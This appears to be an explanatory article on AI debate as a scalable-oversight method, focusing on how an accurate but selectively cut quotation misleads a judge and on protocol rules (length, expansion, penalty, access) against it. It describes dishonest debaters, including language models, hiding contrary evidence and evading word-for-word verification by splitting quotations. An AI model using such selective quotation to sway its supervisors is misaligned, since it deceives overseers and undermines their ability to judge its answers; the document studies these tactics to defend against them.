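# Protocol Rules Against Out-of-Context Quotation in AI Debate

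## How an accurate quotation can mislead a judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, picks the winner. The debaters often quote from a document that the judge has not read. Software can confirm that each quotation matches the document word for word, but an accurate quotation can still give the judge a false belief, because a debater who wants to win chooses which passage to quote and where to cut it. The debate's rules, called its protocol, can restrict that choice or let someone counter its effect.

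### The debate game and the hidden source

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI through debate because training by human approval works only where people can recognize good answers. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska agent objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali agent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this last point and can ignore everything else that could be said about either place.

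The method depends on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, an agent that trains to win debates learns to tell the truth. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Irving and co-authors, 2025) later built an argument for the safety of an AI system on this idea. One of its four main claims is that good performance in the debate game implies a mostly honest system. Misleading quotation threatens that claim because, if a debater can win by taking true sentences out of context, training rewards it for doing so.

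Testing the hypothesis requires debaters who are more capable than the judge, and in 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a substitute for greater ability. In their first experiment, the hidden information was an image of a handwritten digit. Each debater claimed a different digit, and the two took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the dishonest debater had to commit in advance to one false digit, the right answer won 88.9% of the time.

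Quotation out of context was already a problem in that game. A debater could not misreport a pixel but could pick pixels that would fool a judge trained on random ones. Lies succeeded most often when a debater called a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. A blank spot where an 8 has ink would have disproved the 8, but an honest debater could not reveal it.

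In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The stories averaged 27,700 characters. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotation, and highlighting showed the judge which words came verbatim from the story. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% in consultancy, where a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. In the average debate, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters, before deciding.

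In their analysis of the judges' mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest expert in 52% of the consultancies judged wrongly. Debate adds a second expert who can volunteer that evidence, but in 46% of the debates judged wrongly, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and the two answers. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Khan and colleagues add that a future model may be stronger than its supervisor in ways other than access to information.

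Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that in earlier experiments debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise showed no consistent advantage over direct answering. In their own experiments, which hid no source, debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% but gave most of the weaker AI judges no comparable gain. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge likewise sees both the problem and the proposed answer and only has to check them. Rules about quotation matter when the judge knows the source only through people or systems trying to win.

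### What makes a quotation misleading

Consider an invented example. Two debaters dispute whether the north cable of a bridge is sound. The source is a long inspection report, and it contains this passage:

> The north cable shows no sign of corrosion. This finding comes from an old survey of painted sections only. Inspectors have since found corrosion under the paint.

The dishonest debater, who has to argue that the cable is sound, quotes only the first sentence. The quotation is accurate, but a judge who reads nothing else will probably conclude that the cable is sound. Reading all three sentences will lead the judge to the opposite conclusion.

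In a second version of the report, the same sentence appears among harmless ones about the paint color and the next inspection date. The survey's age, the fact that it covered only painted sections, and the later discovery of corrosion are mentioned only in an appendix eighty pages further on.

Ought, a research organization that ran an early experiment on judging claims about film reviews from short quotations, supplied a compact notation for what goes wrong. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text. The expression P(S | q) stands for the probability that a reader should give to S after seeing only q, and P(S | q, t) for the probability after seeing the full text as well. A quotation misleads when

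P(S | q) > 0.6 while P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

In the bridge example, S is "the north cable is sound". The probability of S is well above 0.6 given only the first sentence, but below 0.1 given the whole passage.

The definition applies to a quotation paired with a particular claim. If a debater quotes the same sentence to show that an old survey found no corrosion, the full report supports the claim and the quotation is fair. The definition doesn't mention intent, so an honest debater who reads carelessly can also produce a misleading quotation. Michael and colleagues report honest debaters who misread part of the story. The thresholds are round numbers and leave a gap. A quotation that raises the judge's confidence to 0.9 when the whole text warrants 0.4 does real damage without meeting the definition, so a protocol that attaches consequences to the word "misleading" needs a rule for quotations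 that fall in the gap.

### The arithmetic of selection

How far should an isolated sentence move a judge who knows that a debater picked it? Suppose the judge begins undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that the cable is sound. Suppose also that the judge treats the quoted sentence as typical of the report. A typical sentence about the cable would read this way with probability 0.9 if the cable is sound and with probability 0.1 if it is corroded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

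(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

But the sentence did not reach the judge as a typical one. A debater went through the whole report looking for it, and what the judge has learned is that the search succeeded. Say that a searching debater could find such a sentence in 90% of reports on sound cables and in 60% of reports on corroded ones. The correct calculation is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

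Both calculations use the same sentence and the same starting point. The sentence multiplies the odds of a sound cable by 9 if the judge reads it as typical, but by only 1.5 if the judge reads it as the product of a search.

Length alone can produce the 60% figure for reports on corroded cables. If each statement about a corroded cable independently has a one in ten chance of sounding reassuring when quoted alone, a report with nine statements has a 61% chance of containing at least one reassuring statement. With twenty statements, the chance is 88%. A reassuring quotation from a report that long should raise the judge's probability that the cable is sound only from 0.50 to about 0.53, even if every report on a sound cable contains such a sentence. On these assumptions, a favorable sentence is weaker evidence the longer the source is. The numbers are invented, and statements in a real report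 are rarely independent, but the same pattern holds wherever a longer source gives a debater more to choose from.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements but can leave things out. A reader commenting on the essay says that the listener learns both that the statements are true and that the arguer chose them, and should ask what the arguer would have presented if the evidence had been balanced.

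Many people do not make this correction. In economic experiments, Enke (2020), *What You See Is All There Is*, found that a substantial fraction of participants formed beliefs as though the information in front of them were all the information there was. Enke's 2017 working paper of the same title reports that some subjects corrected fully for the selection, while many stated exactly the beliefs that complete neglect of it would produce. In the bridge example, the first group would answer 0.60 and the second 0.90. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where participants learned from other people's outcomes, and the error grew when those other people were more sophisticated. These experiments make it plausible that judges over-trust quotations, but they do not measure how often this happens in AI debates,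 where an opponent can object.

Teaching every judge to make the correction would solve only part of the problem. When the cable is sound, the honest debater may quote the same sentence, and a properly suspicious judge will again stop at 0.60. The judge can tell the fair quotation from the misleading one only by seeing more of the source.

The opponent is the natural person to correct a misleading quotation. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, even without further evidence. In the bridge example, suppose that when the cable is corroded and the dishonest debater has found a reassuring sentence, the opponent can show the judge the correction 80% of the time, and that no such correction exists when the cable is sound. If the opponent then stays silent, the judge can reasonably raise the probability that the cable is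 sound from 0.60 to 0.88. If the opponent could show the correction only 20% of the time, the judge should raise it to no more than 0.65. A protocol that makes corrections easy to show therefore also helps an honest debater whose quotation needs no correction.

### Where the missing context lies

How easily an opponent can show the judge the correction depends largely on where it appears in the source. In the first bridge report, it comes right after the quotation. The three sentences total 162 characters, so an opponent could quote them all in one turn under the 250-character allowance that Michael and colleagues used. A rule that printed the next two sentences after every quotation would show the judge the correction even without an opponent.

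In the second report, the correction is in one place, an appendix far from the quoted passage. Printing the neighboring sentences doesn't help, and may lead the judge to trust the quotation more because its surroundings are intact. An opponent can still quote the correction in one turn, but only if they find it and have room to use it.

The correction can also be scattered across a document. In a third bridge report, the introduction might date the cable survey to twenty years ago, a table of methods might record that the surveyors did not remove paint, and a chapter on drainage might mention rust-colored water running from the north anchorage. No single passage contradicts "The north cable shows no sign of corrosion", yet a person who reads the whole report will not believe the cable is sound. The opponent has to combine the passages in their own argument, which software cannot certify.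 In Ought's film reviews, sometimes a quotation of about 300 characters would have corrected the false impression where 200 could not, and sometimes the relevant context ran through an entire review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Debate can still work when the evidence is scattered. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context, and their judges still reached 84% accuracy. However, they did not count misleading quotations, so it is unclear from this figure how many of the remaining errors occurred because a correction would not fit into a quotation.

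Protocol designers can choose from four kinds of rules. A length rule sets a minimum length for every excerpt or requires debaters to include the sentences on either side of it. An expansion rule lets the opponent or the judge demand more of the source around a quotation. A penalty rule lets a debater challenge a quotation as misleading and penalizes whoever loses the ruling. An access rule gives the judge the full source to read or search.

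## What word-for-word checking achieves on its own

In debate experiments with a hidden source, software usually marks which words are quoted verbatim from the source. Another rule, whether on length, expansion, penalties or access, is worth adding only if judges do better with it than with this marking alone.

### How the check works

Khan and colleagues built their check for language models that debated questions about science fiction stories. It has five steps.

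1. The instructions tell each debater to put a marker before and after every quotation, and warn that an external fact checker will compare the marked words with the story.
2. Software strips the punctuation from the quotation and from the story, and turns every capital into a lowercase letter.
3. It then searches the story for the resulting string of words.
4. If the string appears, the quotation gets a "verified" label. If not, it gets an "unverified" label. A quotation that the debater forgot to mark gets no label, and the judge treats it as unverified.
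5. The judge reads the labeled arguments, with an instruction to trust only verified quotations. Human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

N(x) is the text x after the second step. A quotation q from a source t counts as verified when N(q) is an unbroken part of N(t).

Khan and colleagues found that under their first instructions, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They took finished debates on 150 questions and changed the labels on one debater's quotations from verified to unverified. Accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's labels they changed. They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more explicitly and to remind the judge of them during its reasoning. After that, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the honest debater's were. Anyone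 who builds a debate protocol can run the same test on their own judge. A judge who passes it will reject invented quotations, but will still give a misleading quotation the same credit as a fair one, because both are labeled verified.

### What the check cannot detect

The check compares only the quotation and the source, so the debater's claim does not affect the result. In the bridge example, the sentence about the north cable gets the verified label whether a debater uses it fairly or misleadingly. It also gets that label in all three versions of the report, wherever the correction appears. Catching a misleading quotation requires reading the claim and the source together, which better string matching cannot do.

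The debater also decides where a quotation starts and stops. If a report says "We found no evidence that the cable is safe", a debater can quote "the cable is safe" and pass the check. Stripping the punctuation also creates a small problem, because it makes a question such as "The cable is safe?" identical to the statement. The check does catch a debater who deletes words from the middle of a passage and joins the ends, because the joined string doesn't occur in the source. But the debater can quote the two ends separately and connect them in their own words.

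A debater can also submit only part of a sentence for verification. In one consultancy that Michael and colleagues published, the consultant wrote that one character "did not believe he was" another, but highlighted only the two characters' names. The location numbers beside the names leave room for exactly five words between them, so the consultant's five words probably came from the story too, but they were not verified. A dishonest consultant could have put different words between the same names. An attentive judge can notice the gap, but one who is skimming may take the whole sentence for a verified quotation.

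A match also does not show who is speaking. A quotation can match the source exactly even when it is a lie told by a character in a story or an opinion that a report sets out in order to reject.

Outside debate, *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), a paper on citations in text written by language models, lists loss of context as the only reason a source failed to support a statement quoted from it. This is the failure one would expect to remain once the quoted words are guaranteed to match the source.

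The check does little harm to honest debaters. A single wrong word makes a quotation unverified, but in Khan and colleagues' study, an honest expert's unverified quotations contributed to only 3% of human judges' wrong decisions in consultancy and to none of those in debate.

### What judges gain from quotations

Khan and colleagues also tested how much quotation matters by running debates and consultancies in which the experts could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. The experts and the judge were all GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time of the experiments in late 2023 and early 2024. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with both, and much higher again with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues attribute the poor result for arguments alone to how easily a dishonest expert can invent a different story when the judge cannot see the real one. They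 still used both in their main experiments because the combination is more natural for human readers.

The success of quotations alone is surprising if selective quotation is a serious danger, because a dishonest expert can still choose misleading quotations. In these stories, the dishonest side apparently gained more from explaining its quotations than from selecting them. One possible reason is that a quotation needs an interpretation before it misleads. Another is that the models were poor at selecting misleading ones. Their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues report that the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model that had learned to win by selective quotation might reverse the result.

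The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from checking. Every condition that allowed quotations also verified them, so the gain from adding quotations combines the value of seeing the source's words with that of knowing they are genuine. The test with altered labels comes closer to isolating the value of knowing they are genuine, but it measures whether a judge follows the labels, which a judge could do without becoming more accurate overall.

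Invented quotations came mostly from weaker debaters. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, and GPT-4-Turbo had a notably low proportion of unverified quotations. If this pattern has continued in newer models, the check now has fewer invented quotations to catch, and more depends on which genuine passages a debater chooses. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to make their decision.

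### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University in 2023. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, and everyone served as both debater and judge. The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so that neither could adapt to the other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge's screen listed all the quotations in the order they appear in the story, which gives some protection against a debater who presents events out of sequence.

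A scoring rule encouraged judges to report their real confidence and to stop when further rounds no longer helped. If p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round, the score is

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who declares the two answers equally likely at the start scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, which is slightly better, and −1.24 in human consultancies, which is worse.

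Accuracy was 84% across 154 debates and 74% across 96 consultancies. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it was also barely significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between judges. The conditions were not perfectly matched, because the consultancies began later in the project, when the group of participants had changed.

Judges did worse in consultancy than in debate, even though they saw more of the story. Michael and colleagues gave a consultant the combined allowance of two debaters, 1,500 characters per turn with up to 500 of quotation. Consultancies also ran longer, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7 for debates. As a result, judges saw an average of 5.8% of the story in consultancies, or about 1,600 characters, compared with 3.5% in debates. The extra 600 characters of genuine text, chosen by one person who may be dishonest, did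 not make up for the lack of an opponent. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues published transcripts, chosen to illustrate the difference between the conditions, in which judges faced the same question under each one. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story, sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The line is genuine, but read alone it supports the wrong answer.

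The dishonest consultant quoted this line repeatedly, along with much of the scene around it. When the judge asked for evidence for the other side, the consultant quoted a later passage about the arrest of two Cuban agents, then ran out of quotation space. About 30 words later, a character reports that the Cubans say "a fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge never saw that line and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

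The dishonest debater relied on the same remark about a disturbance. The honest debater replied with the accusation of framing and a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. To show that Pashkov was the Russian in question, the honest debater added an early line in which he describes himself as short and fat. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 30% to 60% and then to 99%.

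The correction came from passages spread between the first tenth of the story and its last quarter. Printing the sentences around Pashkov's remark would not have supplied the correction, because the consultancy judge had already seen most of that scene. Printing more of the text after the arrest would have revealed the accusation. In a third version, with GPT-4 on both sides, the debaters quoted the remark about a disturbance to support opposite answers, and the judge had to ask each why its reading was better.

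GPT-4 performed poorly as a debater across the experiment. Judges were 78% accurate in its debates and 80% accurate in its consultancies, not a significant difference. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates.

### Debates between language models

Within a few months, Khan and colleagues found that debate between language models did improve judges' accuracy compared with consultancy. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and model judges were right in 76% and 54%. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The second model saw the verification labels but not the story, so it could favor a convincing verified quotation but couldn't tell whether the quotation was misleading.

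When each argument was picked from more candidates, judges became more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. With an opponent present, pressure to persuade helped the correct answer more than the wrong one. This is encouraging for a protocol whose only rule is quote verification, but choosing the best of 16 arguments is much weaker pressure than training a model over many thousands of debates.

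Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which human judges chose wrongly. In consultancy, they found that dishonest consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would refute it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but frequently didn't get it, and then couldn't tell whether the consultant was honest and had none or was dishonest and hiding it. In debate, the honest debater often failed to use a passage in the story that proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim.

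Both teams report these errors as percentages of wrong decisions only. Multiplying each percentage by that team's overall error rate gives the share of all decisions that were wrong and in which the problem also occurred.

| | Michael and colleagues, human experts | Khan and colleagues, model experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in consultancy | 26% | 22% |
| Share of these in which the judge failed to extract key evidence | 52% | 74% |
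| As a share of all consultancies (calculated) | 14% | 16% |
| Wrong decisions in debate | 16% | 12% |
| Share of these in which the honest debater used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| As a share of all debates (calculated) | 7% | 8% |

The two experiments agree closely, although one used people and the other used models. About half of consultants argue for the wrong answer, and only they hide the evidence, so the figures in the third row mean that hidden evidence accompanied a wrong verdict in around three of every ten dishonest consultancies. Adding an opponent removes most of this problem. In 7% or 8% of all debates, the honest debater still fails to produce the right passage and loses.

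A perfect rule for supplying missing context might recover most of those 7 or 8 percentage points. An actual rule would recover fewer, because the missing passage may be far from anything either side quoted. Misleading quotations could also have caused errors that the teams put in other categories. The estimate is especially rough for human debaters, because it depends on only about 25 wrong debates.

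Many of the other errors have nothing to do with context. In the New York experiment, judges overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong. In 33%, they stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in such cases. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations.

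The accuracy of judges who can read the full story gives another estimate of how much debate judges could improve. Khan and colleagues' model judge was 92.5% accurate with the full story and 75.6% accurate with only the debate. The gap was smaller for people. Human debate judges reached 88%, while readers with unlimited time and the full story had scored 89% on a broader set of similar questions, a score Khan and colleagues treat as a minimum for their own set. Michael and colleagues used debaters' opinions on whether the official answers were right to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% for their own questions, which matches the model judge's score by coincidence. Their debate judges scored 8.5 points below that ceiling.

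Based on these figures, a rule that shows the judge more of the source could help model judges most. Human judges may have little room to improve on stories of this length, so an experiment with them could fail to show that a useful rule works.

Khan and colleagues also raised human accuracy without showing anyone more of the story. They had several judges answer the same question, each after reading a separately generated debate, and combined the verdicts, giving more weight to confident judges. This raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Most errors therefore did not recur in every debate on the same question, as they would have if the story contained one misleading passage that always fooled judges. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the benefit comes from averaging out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Repeating a debate is a natural alternative to adding a context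 rule when a protocol designer has a fixed budget, and it does not burden the honest debater.

### Debates about published evidence

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 factual claims about COVID-19 instead of invented stories. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, who received relevant reference sources and had to argue from evidence with proper citations. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were skeptical.

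Judges began with an opinion on each claim and could change it afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate had a clear advantage of 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views. For skeptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

A one-sided case with citations often led judges to give up a correct answer. In 140 consultancies where the judge was right at the start and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of judges were still right at the end. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

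Rahman and colleagues required citations in both formats, so citations cannot explain the difference between the two. Unlike a string match, a citation doesn't guarantee that the source contains the quoted words. It only identifies the source, and someone still has to read it to check that the words are there and that their context supports the claim. The experiment suggests that the advantage of having an opponent extends beyond hidden stories to subjects on which judges already have opinions, but it doesn't measure how often the cited evidence was misleading.

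### Which rules the experiments compared

None of these experiments measured judge accuracy with and without a context rule. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and judges with different beliefs. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds, the length of arguments, the strength of the debaters, the verification labels and whether experts could quote at all, but debaters always chose how much source text to include around a quotation. With GPT-4-Turbo on both sides, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and further rounds brought no improvement, which counts against simply giving debaters more opportunities to quote. Khan and colleagues think it would help if the honest debater selected better quotations.

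Michael and colleagues came closest to comparing context rules when they tried different length limits on arguments and quotations in their pilot debates. Debaters did not always use the full length when limits were longer, and shorter limits sometimes made it hard to make a complete argument. The researchers therefore settled on 250 characters of quotation per turn, and they report no accuracy figures for the limits they rejected.

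## Setting a minimum excerpt length and required surrounding text

A quotation allowance limits how much a debater may quote in one turn, while a length rule sets a minimum, either by requiring every excerpt to reach a certain size or by printing some of the text around it. The debate experiments with hidden stories had only an allowance. The claims below about length rules in debate are therefore inferred from calculation and from research on citations and fact-checking, where the people and models choosing passages were usually not trying to mislead anyone.

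### Characters, sentences or paragraphs

The simplest rule is a minimum number of characters. It stops a debater from quoting three words, but the debater still chooses which way to extend the excerpt. In the first bridge report, the reassuring sentence about the north cable has 43 characters, and the correction follows it. Under a 150-character minimum, the dishonest debater can add the 107 characters before the sentence and leave out the correction.

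A whole-sentence minimum requires every excerpt to start and end at a sentence boundary in the source. This prevents a debater from cutting "the cable is safe" out of "We found no evidence that the cable is safe". It doesn't help when a debater quotes a complete sentence but omits a correction in the next one.

A whole-paragraph minimum catches more out-of-context quotations, because writers often put a statement and its qualification in the same paragraph. Paragraphs are also a common unit for citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on language models that cite evidence, found that 40% of studies used paragraphs, 43% whole documents and 12% sentences. But paragraphs vary widely in length. In the Wikipedia text that Choi, Palomaki and colleagues collected for *Decontextualization* (2021), sentences averaged about 156 characters and paragraphs about 695.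 In a story's dialogue, a paragraph may be one short line, in which case the rule adds no context.

### A fixed number of sentences on each side

Software can instead print a fixed number of sentences, n, before and after each quoted sentence, so the debater cannot choose to show only the text before it or only the text after it. If the average sentence has s characters, one quoted sentence becomes an excerpt of (2n + 1)s characters.

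In the first bridge report, the judge learns from one sentence on each side of the quotation that the finding comes from an old survey that covered only painted sections. That should lower the judge's confidence, but the judge still doesn't know that inspectors later found corrosion. With two sentences on each side, the judge learns this too, and the quotation no longer misleads.

In the second report, the same rule prints only harmless sentences, whether n is one or two. The correction is in the appendix, eighty pages away, so at 25 sentences a page, n would have to be about 2,000 to reach it.

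Required surrounding text can still leave out a nearby passage that corrects a misleading quotation. In the Pashkov debate that Michael and colleagues published, the dishonest debater quoted the spy's remark about a disturbance near the United States. Three sentences later, Pashkov pockets the invoice that he will use to frame the Cubans. A rule requiring the two sentences after a quotation would leave out the invoice. Requiring three would include it, although the judge would still need the honest debater to explain why it matters.

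### Omissions and highlighting

A ban on internal omissions requires a debater to show everything between the first quoted word and the last. Suppose a report reads "The north cable is, according to its manufacturer, sound." The string match that Khan and colleagues used rejects "the north cable is sound" but still lets a debater quote "the north cable is" and "sound" separately. To prevent this, software has to join quotations from the same passage and print the text between them. Some school debate rules also ban such omissions, but rely on penalties to enforce the ban.

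If the protocol already requires whole sentences and one neighboring sentence on each side, the ban adds little. The whole-sentence rule restores the words about the manufacturer, and the neighboring sentences fill any gap of up to two sentences. The ban also prevents honest debaters from cutting an irrelevant clause to save space.

When an excerpt includes text the debater did not choose, the judge may need help finding the words the debater did choose. Highlighting makes those words easy to find, but it can also lead the judge to skip the rest. To reduce this risk, a protocol could show the excerpt without highlighting first and add the highlighting on a second reading. A model judge's instructions can also lead it to discount the surrounding text. *DeepSciVerify* (2026), a system for checking scientific citations, gives a model the cited passage and the paper's abstract, and tells the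 model that the abstract should not override the passage. A debate judge needs the opposite instruction, because the surrounding text is included to override the quotation when the two conflict.

### The cost to a debater with scattered evidence

The protocol designer also has to decide whether the required surrounding text counts against the quotation allowance. If every sentence has 100 characters and the protocol requires one neighboring sentence on each side, quoting a single sentence uses 300 characters. That exceeds the 250-character allowance in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, so a debater could quote nothing unless the designer raised the allowance or exempted the surrounding text.

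Raising the allowance does not treat all cases alike. The table gives the number of characters that a debater needs.

| Required neighbors on each side | One striking sentence | Six consecutive sentences | Six scattered sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| One | 300 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Two | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Without a rule requiring surrounding text, a debater can quote two sentences in a 250-character turn, so quoting six scattered sentences takes three turns. If each quoted sentence must come with one neighboring sentence and the allowance is 300 characters, the same debater needs six turns, while an opponent with one striking sentence still needs only one. Human debates average 2.7 rounds, so the six-sentence case roughly fits into an average debate only without the rule.

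This burden tends to fall on the honest debater. A dishonest debater can often manage with one passage that sounds right, while the honest one may have to combine several to show what the source as a whole supports. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest debater quoted six scattered passages, two in each of three turns. The dishonest debater took all but one quotation from the scene in which Pashkov meets the Cubans. A rule requiring surrounding text would burden the dishonest debater less, because quotations from one scene share much of that text. The actual difference would be smaller than in the table, since three of the honest debater's six passages come from a single conversation.

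Longer excerpts can help an honest debater when the evidence runs through a continuous passage and the allowance has room for it. In its experiment on film reviews, Ought found that judges wrongly rejected 12 of 24 true claims, and it attributed six of these errors partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence. One reviewer conveyed approval through a paragraph of incidents, none of which expressed it alone. A debater who could quote the whole paragraph would have a better case than one limited to a sentence or two.

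The obvious remedy is to count only the words debaters choose toward their quotation limit, so that six scattered sentences again use 600 characters. This also removes an excuse for withholding context. In the Pashkov debate, the judge twice asked the dishonest debater for the whole exchange around the arms sale. The debater replied that its length was 429, over the limit of 250, and quoted only part of it.

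The burden then shifts to the judge, who has to read 1,800 characters instead of 600. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge read an average of about 3,600 characters from the debaters, including about 970 of quotation. If each quotation were a 100-character sentence, adding one neighboring sentence on each side would add about 1,950 characters. At 1,200 characters a minute, the judge would need roughly a minute and a half more, or more than three minutes with two neighboring sentences on each side. That is manageable in a debate this short, but it increases the judge's reading by more than half, and judges in this experiment already overlooked clear arguments.

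Exempting the added text from the character limit also creates a loophole. If only the chosen words count, a debater can quote a five-letter word and the judge will see its whole sentence plus the sentences before and after it. With a 250-character allowance, a debater could quote fifty such words and show the judge up to 15,000 characters, more than half of an average story in the experiment. The protocol can prevent this by counting at least the full sentence that contains the chosen words. A debater could then quote two sentences in a 250-character turn, and the judge would see at most 600 characters.

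### When a sentence can stand alone

A designer could save this reading time by adding context only to sentences that need it. Choi and colleagues studied this need under the name decontextualization, which means rewriting a sentence so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the document. Let s be a sentence and c the sentences before it. A rewritten sentence s′ is valid if

1. a reader can interpret s′ with no context, and
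2. s′ with no context has the same truth-conditional meaning as s in context c.

The truth-conditional meaning of a sentence is what must be the case for the sentence to be true. It excludes implicatures, the conclusions a reader draws beyond the literal statement.

Annotators who read sentences within full Wikipedia pages judged that about 30% could stand alone unchanged, more than 60% could after small edits, and the remaining 10% or so could not be fixed this way. These figures are probably too favorable for debate, because Choi and colleagues left out plot summaries and selected material so that simple edits would work for about 90% of it. In an initial pilot, they found news and literary writing much harder, and the main debate experiments used short stories. Annotators also reported needing the full document for 10% to 20% of examples, so one or two neighboring sentences would not always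 be enough even for basic comprehension.

The document's title was crucial for this task, and section headings were often necessary. A protocol can print both with every quotation, which adds a few characters. In the bridge example, the judge would see at once from a heading such as "Results of the old survey" that the quotation came from the old survey.

However, a sentence that can stand alone can still mislead. Under this definition, "The north cable shows no sign of corrosion" needs almost no editing, because a reader can understand it alone and it means the same thing as it does in the report. It misleads because it leaves out the sentences that follow, and the definition counts only preceding sentences as context. The 30% figure is an estimate of how often a reader can understand a sentence alone, not how often the reader can rely on it.

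A more relevant test, proposed in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), is whether adding the missing context changes a fact-check's verdict. In the paper's example, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker who sees only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposed regulation in healthcare and call the claim false. Naming the podcast and its subject could reverse that verdict. A protocol designer could apply this test by showing judges the same quotations with more and more surrounding text. The final comparison has to be with the full source, because in the second bridge report the judges would reach the same wrong verdict from the first neighbor to the two-thousandth.

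Rewriting a sentence to stand alone is another way to supply context. Human rewrites in the study by Choi and colleagues were on average 24% longer than the original. A 100-character sentence would therefore grow to 124 characters, compared with 300 if the judge also saw two neighboring sentences of the same length. *From Articles to Premises* (Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such rewrites help models check claims. Language models rewrote sentences containing links to sources, taken from 13,106 articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Six models then judged whether claims were true or false, using either the rewrites or the verbatim sentences. The rewrites raised their scores by 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored highest with verbatim sentences, rose from 0.68 to 0.74.

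This is good evidence that isolated sentences lose information readers need, but it is weaker support for rewriting quotations in debate. The rewriting model saw the entire article and the claim, and no one was trying to win. In a debate, a neutral model would have to write the added words, since neither debater would trust the other to write them. String matching could not verify those words. A model told to preserve the meaning of the bridge sentence would also leave its misleading statement in place.

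### How much text helps, and when it buries the point

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared excerpts of different lengths. Four language models received a long document divided into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, then answered questions and cited blocks in support. Another model judged whether each cited block was relevant and whether the cited blocks together supported the statement they were cited for. The citation score combines these two judgments.

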